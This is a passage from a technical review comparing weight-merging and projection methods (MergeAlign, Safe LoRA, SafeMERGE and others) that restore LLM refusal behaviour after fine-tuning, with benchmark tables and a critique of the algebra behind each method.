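| MergeAlign | 61.33 | 66.4 | 99.67 | 74.07 | 99.70 |

On average, MergeAlign was as safe as the aligned model and almost as skilled as the expert. It kept 99 per cent of the medical expert's advantage over the aligned model and 89 per cent of the financial expert's. On the other set of safety prompts, MergeAlign raised the medical model's share of safe answers from 29.7 to 98.3 per cent.

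The averages conceal large differences between datasets. On PubMedQA the merged model scored 66.4 per cent, which keeps only 54 per cent of the expert's advantage. On ConvFinQA, which tests calculations from financial reports, accuracy fell from 74.4 to 67.6 per cent and the merged model kept 45 per cent of the advantage. Gains on other datasets made up for these losses. The merged model beat the expert by 4.6 points on a test of whether two medical questions mean the same thing, and by 8.8 points on a test of sentiment in financial news. These gains would not help a hospital that wants only the PubMedQA skill.

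MergeAlign also did better than a common form of safety training. Thakkar and colleagues used ORPO to train the medical expert model on human preferences. When they updated all its weights, 89.6 per cent of its BeaverTails answers were safe and its medical average fell to 58.6, both worse than MergeAlign's results. The merge took three or four minutes on one graphics processor.

Thakkar and colleagues repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, merging a coding expert and a mathematics expert with the general instruct model. Merging made the coding model safer with little loss of skill, but it made the mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics. They suggest that mathematical reasoning is very sensitive to changes in the weights. In terms of the curvature argument, the alignment vector may point in a steep direction for that model, or the two vectors together may move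 it too far for the argument, which assumes small changes, to apply. Dropping half the changes with DARE before merging helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

This failure is compatible with RESTA's good result on GSM8K because the two experiments differ in the size of the shifts and the content of the safety vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model briefly on school math problems, then repaired it with half of a vector made to isolate safety. Thakkar and colleagues added the whole alignment vector to a specialist model. Neither experiment can test a claim as broad as "merging works for mathematics".

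### When a merge spreads unsafe behaviour

Averaging does not inherently favour the safer model. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular merging methods and found that they pass on unsafe behaviour along with expertise. A developer who combines several specialised models can therefore end up with an unsafe one, even if some of the originals reliably refused harmful requests. They generated safety and task examples and used both to choose the merging weights, optimising safety as another skill. Unlike a fixed average, this method requires data and a search for the weights.

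The same danger appears when only two models are merged, if one is a base model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports merging two instruct models, each with its own base model, to make their confidence better calibrated. As the share of base weights grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, so the merges had weakened the models' restraint without adding hazardous knowledge.

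The successful repairs all drew on a very safe model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave safe answers to 99.3 per cent of the BeaverTails prompts, and Thakkar and colleagues warn that a weaker aligned model might give a smaller benefit. In Farn and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 9.1 per cent of HEx-PHI prompts before fine-tuning, so a merge that reversed all of the safety loss would still have left the model with that rate of harmful answers.

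## 2024: Projecting selected layers with Safe LoRA

RESTA and plain merging move the weights in every layer that fine-tuning changed. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) proposed editing only some of those layers. They released the paper in May 2024 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The method passes each layer's LoRA update through a filter built from the changes that alignment training made to that layer. If the filtered update points in a very different direction from the original, it replaces the original. The method needs the weights of the base and aligned models, but no data or further training.

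### The method step by step

A "layer" here is a single weight matrix with a LoRA update. Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks, and Hsu and colleagues trained updates for the query and value matrices in each block's attention mechanism, for a total of 64 layers.

For each layer, the method starts with the alignment matrix

V = W_aligned − W_base.

This is the same difference that MergeAlign adds to an expert model, so it also mixes helpfulness with safety. Hsu and colleagues tried replacing the base model with an aligned model they had fine-tuned on a few harmful examples. Both versions produced about equally safe repaired models, so they kept the base model, which developers of open models often publish.

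The next step turns V into a projector,

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

A projector keeps the part of a vector that lies inside a chosen subspace and removes the rest. For example, projecting (3, 4) onto the horizontal axis gives (3, 0). Here the subspace consists of all linear combinations of V's columns, and Hsu and colleagues assume that it represents safety.

Computing the inverse took 2.17 seconds per layer on a fast graphics processor, so they replaced P with

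C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F,

where the Frobenius norm ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This took 0.0086 seconds. Over 64 layers, the substitute saves a little more than two minutes.

The method then compares the LoRA update ΔW with its filtered version CΔW by their cosine,

ρ = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖_F ‖CΔW‖_F).

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A cosine of 1 means the two matrices point in the same direction. If the cosine ρ is below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW, and otherwise the layer keeps its update. A user can instead fix a number K and project the K layers with the lowest cosines. Either τ or K serves as the repair strength. Djuhera and colleagues point out that because ΔW is the product of two small factors, multiplying one of them by C is enough. The result is still a LoRA update.

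### The exact projector and its substitute

Some consequences of these formulas affect how to interpret the method. They are deductions from the algebra, and Hsu and colleagues do not discuss them. If V is square and has full rank, meaning that none of its columns is a combination of the others, then V has an inverse and

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I.

The query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B are square, with 4,096 rows and columns. The difference between two sets of trained weights will usually have full rank, even if most of the change lies in a few directions. When it does, the exact projector is the identity matrix, so projecting an update leaves it unchanged. The cosine between the original and projected updates is then 1 in every layer, and no threshold triggers a repair.

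Yet when Hsu and colleagues tested the exact projector on Llama-2 trained only on harmful examples, it lowered the average harm grade from 4.66 to 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5. An identity matrix would have left the grade unchanged. The V matrices may not have had full rank, which the paper does not report, or the computed inverses may have been inaccurate, which can easily happen when V is very weak in some directions.

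The substitute C is not a true projector. The singular value decomposition of V gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a strength σ. C multiplies the part of an update along each direction by σ²/‖V‖_F, rather than by 1 or 0 as a projector would. For an n × n matrix, C's factors average ‖V‖_F/n, which is also the root-mean-square size of V's entries.

That average is probably tiny. If alignment training changed the weights in a 4096 × 4096 layer by 0.001 on this measure, ‖V‖_F would be 4.1 and the average factor would be 0.001. A direction that held a tenth of V's squared length would have a factor of 0.41, but most of a typical update would nearly vanish. With changes of this size, projecting a layer nearly deletes its LoRA update and restores the aligned weights.

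### What the cosine measures

As a small example of the test, let V = diag(3, 1), the 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal. Its norm is √10, or 3.16, so C = diag(9, 1)/3.16 ≈ diag(2.85, 0.32). These entries are far larger than real weight changes, but the cosine does not depend on the scale of V.

| Update | After multiplying by C | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2.85, 0.32) | 0.78 |
| (1, 0) | (2.85, 0) | 1 |
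| (0, 1) | (0, 0.32) | 1 |

The update (0, 1) gets a perfect score, although it lies entirely in the direction that alignment training changed less, where C would shrink it by about two thirds. The update (1, 1) scores lower because C rescales its two parts by different amounts. The cosine therefore measures how unevenly C rescales an update, not how much of the update lies along the main directions of alignment.

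Reversing an update leaves its score unchanged because the minus signs cancel. The update ΔW = −V returns a layer to the base model, undoing all its alignment training. In the example it scores 0.96, the same as +V, so any threshold up to 0.96 would leave it in place. The cosine also can't be negative, since its numerator ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ equals ‖VᵀΔW‖_F²/‖V‖_F. A low score is therefore not evidence that an update works against alignment.

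The score also depends on how many strong directions V has, even when the update is unrelated to V. If V has 500 equally strong directions out of 4,096 and no strength in the others, an update spread evenly over all 4,096 scores √(500/4096) = 0.35. With 2,000 strong directions, it would score 0.70. Two layers can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold because alignment training changed them differently, even if fine-tuning affected both alike.

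Only experiments can establish whether the cosine is still a useful rule of thumb, and the published ones disagree. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, argue that cosine similarity distinguishes poorly between very large matrices. When they used the cosine to select ten layers of a model, most were near the beginning and end, while the layers they selected with their own distance measure were spread throughout. They then tested both measures on Llama-2 after training it on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples. Projecting the layers selected with their measure gave a summary score of 31.12 and an attack success rate of 6.73 per cent, compared with 29.15 and 8.57 per cent for Safe LoRA. These differences are small, and one harm grade they report elsewhere, 0.79, is below the minimum of their 1-to-5 scale.

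Djuhera and colleagues use the same cosine test in SafeMERGE and defend it as a reliable proxy for lost safety. They interpret a low score as a sign that an update is perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction, although the algebra shows that the test can't detect opposition. In their experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, selecting layers by Euclidean distance gave 42.10 per cent accuracy on GSM8K and a harmfulness score of 17.40 per cent, while selecting by cosine gave 78.50 and 8.80. But the aligned model alone scores 73.80 on GSM8K, so a drop to 42.10 seems too large for the choice of layers to explain by itself. The result also conflicts with that of Ao and colleagues, whose measure, as written, ranks layers exactly as Euclidean distance does, because it subtracts the same average from every layer's distance and divides by the same spread.

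Ao and colleagues keep the exact projector formula but don't discuss the full-rank case. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, avoid the problem by building true projectors from only enough of V's strongest directions to account for 95 per cent of its squared length. They still call the resulting subspace a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with changes unrelated to safety.

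### Results on harmful data and Alpaca

Hsu and colleagues tested the fast version with C on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had compiled. They report the average harm grade that GPT-4 gave the answers and the attack success rate, the share of answers that contain no phrase from a list of common refusals. The attack success rate can overstate harm, because a harmless answer without such a phrase also counts as a successful attack.

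The next table covers training on 100 harmful examples and on Alpaca. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended conversation questions, and GPT-4 grades the model's answers from 1 to 10.

| Model and training data | MT-Bench: aligned | MT-Bench: LoRA | MT-Bench: Safe LoRA | Harm grade: aligned | Harm grade: LoRA | Harm grade: Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, harmful only | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 | 1.058 | 4.66 | 1.055 |
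| Llama-3, harmful only | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 | 1.097 | 4.637 | 1.10 |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 | 1.058 | 2.25 | 1.09 |

For the harmful-only data, Hsu and colleagues projected every layer. Llama-2 returned almost exactly to its starting point, with its attack success rate falling from 95.76 per cent to the aligned model's 3.03. Llama-3's MT-Bench score had risen during the harmful training, and the repair removed that gain as well. This is what one would expect if C nearly deletes an update. Discarding the LoRA update would have worked equally well in both cases, so these runs do not test whether the method can preserve a useful skill. After full fine-tuning of Llama-2, the repair similarly lowered the harm grade from 4.71 to 1.05 and the attack success rate to 3.03 per cent.

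On Alpaca, a dataset with no intentionally harmful examples, Safe LoRA cut Llama-2's attack success rate from 86.67 to 6.67 per cent. But fine-tuning on Alpaca had lowered the model's MT-Bench score, so there was again no gain to preserve. Hsu and colleagues left out Llama-3 because fine-tuning it at a suitable learning rate raised its attack success rate by only about 3 points.

SafeInstruct left the attack success rate on Alpaca at 80 per cent, but the comparison is unfair to it. Hsu and colleagues set the number of safety examples at 10 per cent of the harmful dataset's size, which put ten among Alpaca's 50,098 examples. Bianchi and colleagues had needed at least 500 for a substantial effect on a smaller dataset. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that SafeInstruct needs enough examples to work and count this as a drawback.

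### Results on dialogue summaries

Dialogue summarization tests the trade-off better because the aligned models were poor at it and fine-tuning helped a lot. Hsu and colleagues trained on 1,000 dialogues, with or without 100 harmful examples mixed in. They scored summaries of 200 other dialogues by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Both sets of figures in the table are percentages.

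| Model and training data | ROUGE-1: aligned | ROUGE-1: LoRA | ROUGE-1: Safe LoRA | Attack success: aligned | Attack success: LoRA | Attack success: Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, dialogues and harmful | 34.00 | 50.66 | 49.79 | 3.03 | 45.45 | 8.79 |
| Llama-2, dialogues only | 34.00 | 49.57 | 50.96 | 3.03 | 9.70 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3, dialogues and harmful | 28.66 | 49.37 | 49.04 | 6.36 | 20.61 | 10.30 |
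| Llama-3, dialogues only | 28.66 | 49.04 | 47.64 | 6.36 | 7.27 | 6.97 |
| Gemma, dialogues and harmful | 32.38 | 49.95 | 46.49 | 2.12 | 93.33 | 32.42 |

When the fine-tuning data included harmful examples, the repair kept 95 per cent of Llama-2's gain in ROUGE-1 and undid 86 per cent of its safety loss, measured by attack success. For Llama-3 the figures were 98 and 72 per cent. Google's Gemma kept 80 per cent of its gain but still failed to refuse almost a third of the harmful requests.

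The rows with only ordinary dialogues are closest to the case of a user with harmless data. The repair made Llama-2 safer and slightly better at the task. Llama-3 had lost hardly any safety, and the repair lowered its ROUGE-1 score by 1.4 points, or 7 per cent of its gain, while preventing one more failure to refuse in 330 requests. A user would do better to measure the safety loss first and skip the repair if the loss is small.

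Even with its ten safety examples, SafeInstruct performed similarly to Safe LoRA on the mixed data for the two Llama models. On Llama-2, it had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.21 and an attack success rate of 10.30 per cent, so neither method was better on both measures. On Llama-3, it was slightly safer than Safe LoRA, with an attack success rate of 8.48 per cent, but 0.12 points worse at summarising. On Gemma, its attack success rate was still 90.61 per cent.

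Results also varied a lot between runs. In an additional experiment, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2 on what seems to be the same mixture as in the main experiment, with 10 per cent harmful data. Before any repair, the model's attack success rate was 18.18 per cent, compared with 45.45 per cent in the main experiment. Differences of a few points between defences may therefore be noise.

### How many layers to project

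For Llama-2 on the mixed dialogue data, Hsu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.35 and projected 7 of the 64 layers, or 11 per cent. For Llama-3 they had to project about 35 per cent, which they attribute to its weaker alignment. They also projected more layers as the share of harmful data grew, from 7 at 10 per cent to 18 at 30 per cent and 34 at 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the repair reduced Llama-2's attack success rate from 80.91 to 10.30 per cent, and its ROUGE-1 score was 49.71, slightly above the unrepaired model's 48.24.

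Hsu and colleagues chose a setting by varying the threshold on the mixed dialogue data and plotting harm against ROUGE-1. Projecting more layers generally lowered ROUGE-1. They judged projecting about 11 per cent of layers to be the best balance, with a loss of less than 2 points of ROUGE-1. They also say that the harm grade fell by more than 2 at this setting, but their main results show a fall from 2.63 to 1.30. The lowest grade is 1, so a fall of more than 2 from 2.63 is impossible. The plot used the same model and task as the main result, so the main result is not an independent test of the chosen setting.

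Djuhera and colleagues later tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 on four models trained on GSM8K and PubMedQA. Projecting more layers made the models safer but less accurate, as in the original study. When they built V for Qwen-2 from a version tuned on 500 safety examples, most projections matched those from the ordinary reference models. The method is therefore fairly robust to the choice of reference, but this also suggests that the extra safety training had little effect on which layers the test selected.

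A threshold that works for one model may fail on another, and the failure can go unnoticed without a safety test. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that 0.35 selected very few layers, so they used 0.5, the default in the released code. They trained two newer models on 19,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate of Gemma-3-4B from 48.85 to 4.04 per cent with no loss on the task. With the same threshold, the attack success rate of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 60.58 to 62.12 per cent, and its task performance fell by 2 points.

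Hsu and colleagues did not compare their selected layers with an equal number chosen at random, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit comes from the cosine test and how much would come from weakening the update in any 7 layers.

### Why projection costs accuracy

A true projector divides an update into two parts,

ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW.

The repair keeps PΔW and discards (I − P)ΔW. It uses no task examples or harmful prompts, so it discards any task skill in (I − P)ΔW along with any harm. C works similarly, except that it shrinks most directions instead of removing some completely. As with RESTA, the drop in accuracy depends on the size of the edit and the curvature of the task loss. Layers also learn together during fine-tuning, so weakening the update in one can disrupt others that depend on it. Editing only a few layers limits both kinds of damage.

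Safe LoRA adds no safe behaviour and has no direct way to strengthen refusals. The repaired layer is W_aligned + CΔW, so shrinking ΔW can at most restore W_aligned. RESTA adds a safety vector, which can make a model more cautious than the aligned model. Safe LoRA is less likely than RESTA to make a model refuse harmless requests, although Hsu and colleagues did not test this.

Averaging with the aligned model has the same limit. Averaging shrinks the update equally in every layer, while Safe LoRA shrinks it strongly in a few layers and leaves the rest unchanged. Hsu and colleagues did not compare Safe LoRA with averaging, so their results don't show which keeps more accuracy at a given level of safety.

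There is also some evidence against relying on one fixed subspace for all tasks. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of LoRA updates for several professional fields, one with safety examples in the data and one without. The difference between the two is the correction that would make the unsafe update safe. The corrections for different fields were nearly at right angles to each other, so one suited to a medical model would do little for a legal one. However, the researchers started from base models, which had no refusals to lose, so the result may not carry over fully to aligned models whose safety has been weakened by fine-tuning.

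A weakly aligned model is another obstacle, because V can only capture the alignment training that the model received. *Safe LoRA* used Llama models that already refused most harmful requests. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports poor results with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model, so it used Zephyr-7B instead, with thresholds between 0.85 and 0.95.

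## 2025: SafeMERGE, which merges only the layers that drift

SafeMERGE chooses layers with the same cosine test as Safe LoRA. It mixes the update in each selected layer with the update from a second adapter (a set of LoRA updates) trained to answer harmful requests safely, whereas Safe LoRA shrinks the update. Djuhera and colleagues presented an early version, covering two models, at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They published a fuller version, covering four models, in the Findings of ACL 2026, a language-processing venue.

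### The algorithm

The method needs the base model, the aligned model and two adapters.

1. Fine-tune the aligned model on the task with LoRA, as usual. This gives a task update ΔW_f for each layer.
2. Train a second LoRA adapter on the same aligned model, using harmful requests paired with safe answers. This gives a safe update ΔW_s for each layer.
3. For each layer, compute ρ, the cosine between ΔW_f and its filtered version CΔW_f.
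4. If ρ is at least the threshold τ, keep ΔW_f. If it is lower, replace ΔW_f with αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s.

Suppose τ is 0.7 and α is 0.8. A layer with ρ = 0.78 keeps its task update. A layer with ρ = 0.55 falls below the threshold, so every entry in its update changes. If one entry is 0.10 in the task update and −0.05 in the safe update, the new value is

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.07.

Averaging with the aligned model at the same weight would have given 0.08, because the aligned model's update is zero. The safe adapter contributes the remaining −0.01. In the selected layers, SafeMERGE therefore combines two older repairs. It shrinks the task update to 80 per cent, as merging with the aligned model does, and adds a safety vector at a strength of 0.2, as RESTA does.

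At τ = 0 no layer changes, because the cosine is never negative. At τ = 1 every layer merges except any that score exactly 1, and the result is an ordinary weighted average of the two adapters. At α = 1 the method changes nothing, whatever the threshold. At α = 0 it replaces the task update in the selected layers with the safe one.

The safe adapter does not affect which layers are chosen, since ρ depends only on the task update and the difference between the aligned and base models. The test may therefore select a layer that the safe adapter barely changed, in which case merging mostly just shrinks the task update.

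### The safe adapter

Djuhera and colleagues trained safe adapters on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' publicly available safety data, for ten passes each, and kept the safest one for each model. The table shows the percentage harmfulness scores of two aligned models with each adapter.

| Safety examples | Llama-2, DirectHarm | Llama-2, HEx-PHI | Qwen-2, DirectHarm | Qwen-2, HEx-PHI |
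|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 5.00 | 2.00 | 18.20 | 11.50 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 15.50 | 9.90 |
| 500 | 1.80 | 2.60 | 6.80 | 3.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 7.50 | 3.00 |
| 2,500 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 9.20 | 6.90 |

More data did not always help. Qwen-2 was less safe with 2,500 examples than with 500. For Llama-2, the DirectHarm results with 500 and 1,000 examples differed by two answers out of 400.

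The table also shows why a separate safe adapter can be worth training. Averaging with the aligned Qwen-2 moves a fine-tuned model's harmfulness score towards 18.20 per cent, while averaging with the best safe adapter moves it towards about 7 per cent. Djuhera and colleagues argue that developers should not assume an instruct model is safe enough to merge with. They cite Mistral-7B-Instruct as a poorly aligned example, and they found Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct noticeably less safe than Llama-2-7B-Chat.

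This extra training complicates comparisons with Safe LoRA and a plain merge, which use no safety examples. If SafeMERGE ends up safer, the reason may be the additional data and not the way it combines layers. SafeInstruct is a better comparison because it draws on the same collection.

A developer needs only one safe adapter for each aligned model and can reuse it for every task. This assumes that a correction learned on the aligned model still works after fine-tuning has changed the weights. RESTA makes the same assumption about its safety vector. Arazzi and colleagues found that different professional fields needed nearly perpendicular corrections, which is a reason to doubt this assumption, although they started from base models.

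The adapter could also make a model refuse harmless requests. It is trained only on safe answers to harmful requests, with ten passes over the data, and Bianchi and colleagues had already found that too many such examples cause this problem. Giving the adapter a weight of 0.2 in about half of the layers should reduce the effect, but measuring by how much would require a test with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Djuhera and colleagues checked general ability with IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and MMLU, a test of knowledge, but neither measures needless refusals.

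### Why merge only some of the layers

Merging only the layers that fail the test lets the others keep everything they learned from the task. The failing layers receive weights trained for safe answers, whereas projection can only remove something from them. Djuhera and colleagues therefore expected a better balance of accuracy and safety than Hsu and colleagues had achieved with projection.

Each "layer" in SafeMERGE is again a single query or value matrix with its LoRA update. At thresholds around 0.7, Djuhera and colleagues merged between 44 and 61 per cent of these layers: 28 of 64 in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1, and 34 of 56 in both Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5. Hsu and colleagues projected only 7 of 64 in their main Llama-2 experiment, but each SafeMERGE edit is milder because it keeps most of the task update.

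A rough calculation puts the size of the whole edit in perspective. Suppose the two adapters differ by the same distance in every layer. Moving 28 of Llama-2's 64 layers a fifth of the way towards the safe adapter then changes the weights by the same total distance as moving all 64 layers 13 per cent of the way, since

√(28/64) × 0.20 ≈ 0.13.

A fair test of selection would therefore compare the selective merge at α = 0.8 with a full merge at about α = 0.87. If the selective merge kept more accuracy at the same harmfulness, the advantage would come from the choice of layers. If the two performed equally, the full merge would be simpler, since it needs neither the base model nor a threshold. The published curves do not include this comparison. One set varies τ at a fixed α, so it ends in a full merge at the original strength, and the other varies α at a fixed τ.

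### What the two settings do

Raising τ merged more layers, which made the models safer and eventually less accurate. Djuhera and colleagues judged that the best balance on GSM8K came at a τ of 0.65 for Qwen-2, while Llama-2 needed 0.7 and Llama-3.1 needed 0.75. They held α at 0.8 for the two Llama models and 0.7 for Qwen-2.

Merging as few as eight layers substantially reduced harmfulness. The cosine test may find the layers where fine-tuning did the most damage, or any small step back from the fine-tuned weights may help safety more than it hurts the task. Under the quadratic approximation used earlier for plain averaging, moving 10 per cent of the way back to the aligned model undoes 19 per cent of the safety loss and gives up only 1 per cent of the improvement in task loss. Merging eight randomly chosen layers for comparison would show how much the test contributes.

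Lowering α gives the safe adapter more weight, which again made the models safer but less accurate. The best results came with α between 0.6 and 0.9. Djuhera and colleagues also tried RESTA's kind of weighting, which keeps the whole task update and adds up to half of the second adapter, but weights that summed to 1 worked better. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from shrinking the task update.

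The two settings can partly substitute for each other, since a user can make a large change to a few layers or a small change to many. The right α also depends on how each adapter was trained. If longer training makes the safe adapter's entries twice as large, the same 20 per cent weight adds twice as much to the layer.

DirectHarm and HEx-PHI have no separate prompts for tuning, so Djuhera and colleagues chose their settings on the test sets, as they say earlier studies had done. To check for overfitting, they repeated the search for Llama-3.1 and GSM8K on 20 per cent of the data and tested the chosen settings on the other 80 per cent. The search gave a τ of about 0.7, close to the earlier 0.75, and the scores were consistent with their main results. They conclude that the best settings depend on how the layers drift and not on the particular test data. That conclusion is broad for a check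 on one model and one task. The sample was also small, since a fifth of DirectHarm is only 80 prompts and a single answer moves the score by 1.25 points.

They later reused their chosen thresholds for three sets of telecommunications questions, with α = 0.7 for every model. This tests the settings better for accuracy than for safety, because the tasks were new but the harmful prompts were the same.

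Replacing the cosine with Euclidean distance appeared to have a much larger effect than either setting. But the choice of layers alone probably does not explain that drop in accuracy, as discussed for Safe LoRA.

### Linear, DARE and TIES merging

A user can replace the weighted average in step 4 with another merging formula. Djuhera and colleagues compared the linear average with DARE, which drops some changes at random and enlarges the rest, and TIES, which trims small changes and then resolves sign conflicts. All figures in the table are percentages, and "harm" is the DirectHarm score.

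| Model and task | Accuracy: aligned | Accuracy: linear | Accuracy: DARE | Accuracy: TIES | Harm: aligned | Harm: linear | Harm: DARE | Harm: TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 22.67 | 26.96 | 26.80 | 26.46 | 5.00 | 7.50 | 8.10 | 5.80 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 55.20 | 72.20 | 72.40 | 55.20 | 5.00 | 8.10 | 7.90 | 4.30 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 73.80 | 78.50 | 78.20 | 74.20 | 11.30 | 8.80 | 9.50 | 12.90 |
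| Llama-3.1, PubMedQA | 74.40 | 79.00 | 78.70 | 74.60 | 11.30 | 9.10 | 9.60 | 13.80 |
| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 58.38 | 72.90 | 72.60 | 60.73 | 18.20 | 8.20 | 8.30 | 15.80 |
| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 73.60 | 80.30 | 79.90 | 75.40 | 18.20 | 8.50 | 8.30 | 18.50 |
| Qwen-2.5, GSM8K | 54.60 | 78.40 | 78.10 | 56.70 | 14.20 | 10.10 | 10.30 | 15.50 |
| Qwen-2.5, PubMedQA | 73.20 | 79.50 | 79.30 | 75.10 | 14.20 | 11.10 | 11.00 | 14.40 |

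Merging with DARE instead of the linear formula made almost no difference. Accuracy always stayed within 0.4 points of the linear merge and the DirectHarm score within 0.7, gaps too small to separate the two methods on test sets of this size. The linear merge is simpler, so it is the sensible default.

TIES worked well only for Llama-2 on GSM8K, where it was safer than the linear merge and lost half a point of accuracy. In the other seven rows, it removed most or all of the task gain. For example, Qwen-2.5 scored 56.70 per cent on GSM8K with TIES and 78.40 per cent with the linear merge.

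Djuhera and colleagues suggest that TIES fails to suppress harmful directions and may even reinforce them, and they leave a fuller explanation to later work. The scores fit better with the idea that TIES cancelled most of what both adapters had learned, because accuracy and harmfulness both ended within 2.5 points of the aligned model's in all seven rows. If TIES had reinforced the harm from fine-tuning, the models should have ended closer to the fine-tuned ones, which scored 20 per cent or more on DirectHarm for Llama-3.1 and both Qwen models. It is still odd that accuracy fell so far, because about half of the layers kept their full task updates if the thresholds were the same as for the linear merge.

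### Averaging the factors is a different operation

The formula in step 4 averages whole updates. But a LoRA adapter stores each update as two small factors, A and B, whose product is ΔW. It is tempting to average the A factors, average the B factors and multiply the results. This gives a different update, as the expansion in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) makes clear:

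(αA_f + (1 − α)A_s)(αB_f + (1 − α)B_s) = α²A_fB_f + (1 − α)²A_sB_s + α(1 − α)(A_fB_s + A_sB_f).

At α = 0.8, the task update gets a weight of 0.64 instead of 0.8, and the safe update gets 0.04 instead of 0.2. The two mixed terms, which combine a factor from one adapter with a factor from the other, each get 0.16. Weighting the factors by the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 would restore the intended weights, but it would also raise each mixed term to 0.4, twice the weight of the safe update.

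The mixed terms have no useful meaning in general. In each adapter, one factor compresses the layer's input into a few numbers, the other expands those numbers into an output, and training fits the two to each other. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) notes that nothing guarantees that one adapter's expanding factor can use the numbers another adapter's compressing factor produces. In tests reported in *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), merging the factors separately lowered performance by more than 10 per cent on average compared with merging the products.

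Averaging factors has another flaw, which is that the merged result can change even when neither adapter's behavior does. Suppose that, for a single entry, the task factors are 0.5 and 0.2, with product 0.10, and the safe factors are 0.5 and −0.1, with product −0.05. At α = 0.8 the averaged factors are 0.5 and 0.14, and their product is 0.07, the same as in the earlier example. Reversing the signs of both safe factors, to −0.5 and 0.1, leaves their product at −0.05, so the safe adapter behaves the same. But the averaged factors become 0.3 and 0.18, and their product falls to 0.054.

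The difference matters in practice because PEFT, a widely used library for LoRA adapters, offers both operations. According to Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, PEFT's "linear" mode takes weighted sums of the separate factors, as do the standard versions of its DARE and TIES modes. The "svd" mode forms the combined product and then approximates it with new factors. The "cat" mode places the factors side by side, so that their product is the weighted sum of the original updates. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) explains that concatenation with suitable scaling gives the exact average but raises the rank. For example, two rank-8 adapters become one of rank 16. Hugging Face recommends trying "cat" first.

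SafeMERGE's published formula averages the products of each adapter's two factors. Djuhera and colleagues mention PEFT only in describing their copy of RESTA, not SafeMERGE's own merge, so anyone using the released code should check whether it averages the products or the factors. One way is to reverse the signs of both factors throughout the safe adapter and merge again. This leaves the products unchanged, so if the merged model changes, the code is averaging factors.

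Djuhera and colleagues mention PEFT's linear and DARE-linear merging for their copy of RESTA. If they used the standard versions, their copy contains mixed terms that are not in Bhardwaj and colleagues' formula. These terms may account for some of the accuracy that RESTA loses in Djuhera and colleagues' comparison.

### What it costs to use

The merge takes little compute. Djuhera and colleagues say the work grows in proportion to the number of adapter parameters, which they put at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the model. The rank-8 adapters they describe for Llama-2 are smaller still, with 4.2 million parameters, or about 0.06 per cent. The cosine test also needs the full aligned and base matrices, so the work depends on their size too, but it remains small. Hsu and colleagues measured 0.0086 seconds per layer for their filter, and at that rate 64 layers would take about half a second.

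Access to the weights can be a bigger obstacle, because the user needs both the base model and the aligned one, and some developers release only the aligned version. For Llama-2-7B, each model takes up about 13 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

The safe adapter requires one separate training run for each aligned model. That run makes ten passes over 1,000 examples, processing 10,000 in total, compared with more than 40,000 for the GSM8K adapter.

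Tuning the threshold and weight probably takes more computing time than merging. Testing each candidate model on GSM8K, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI requires generating 2,049 answers. A search over five thresholds and four weights produces 20 candidates and about 41,000 answers, and a judge model has to evaluate the 14,600 that respond to harmful prompts.

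## SafeMERGE's results on GSM8K and PubMedQA

Djuhera and colleagues tested SafeMERGE against four other defences on school mathematics and biomedical questions. SafeMERGE kept nearly all the accuracy gained from fine-tuning and usually resulted in the fewest harmful answers. Its safety advantage was clearest on Qwen-2 and small on Llama-2. Most accuracy differences between SafeMERGE and the defences closest to it are too small to distinguish from chance.

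### The experiment

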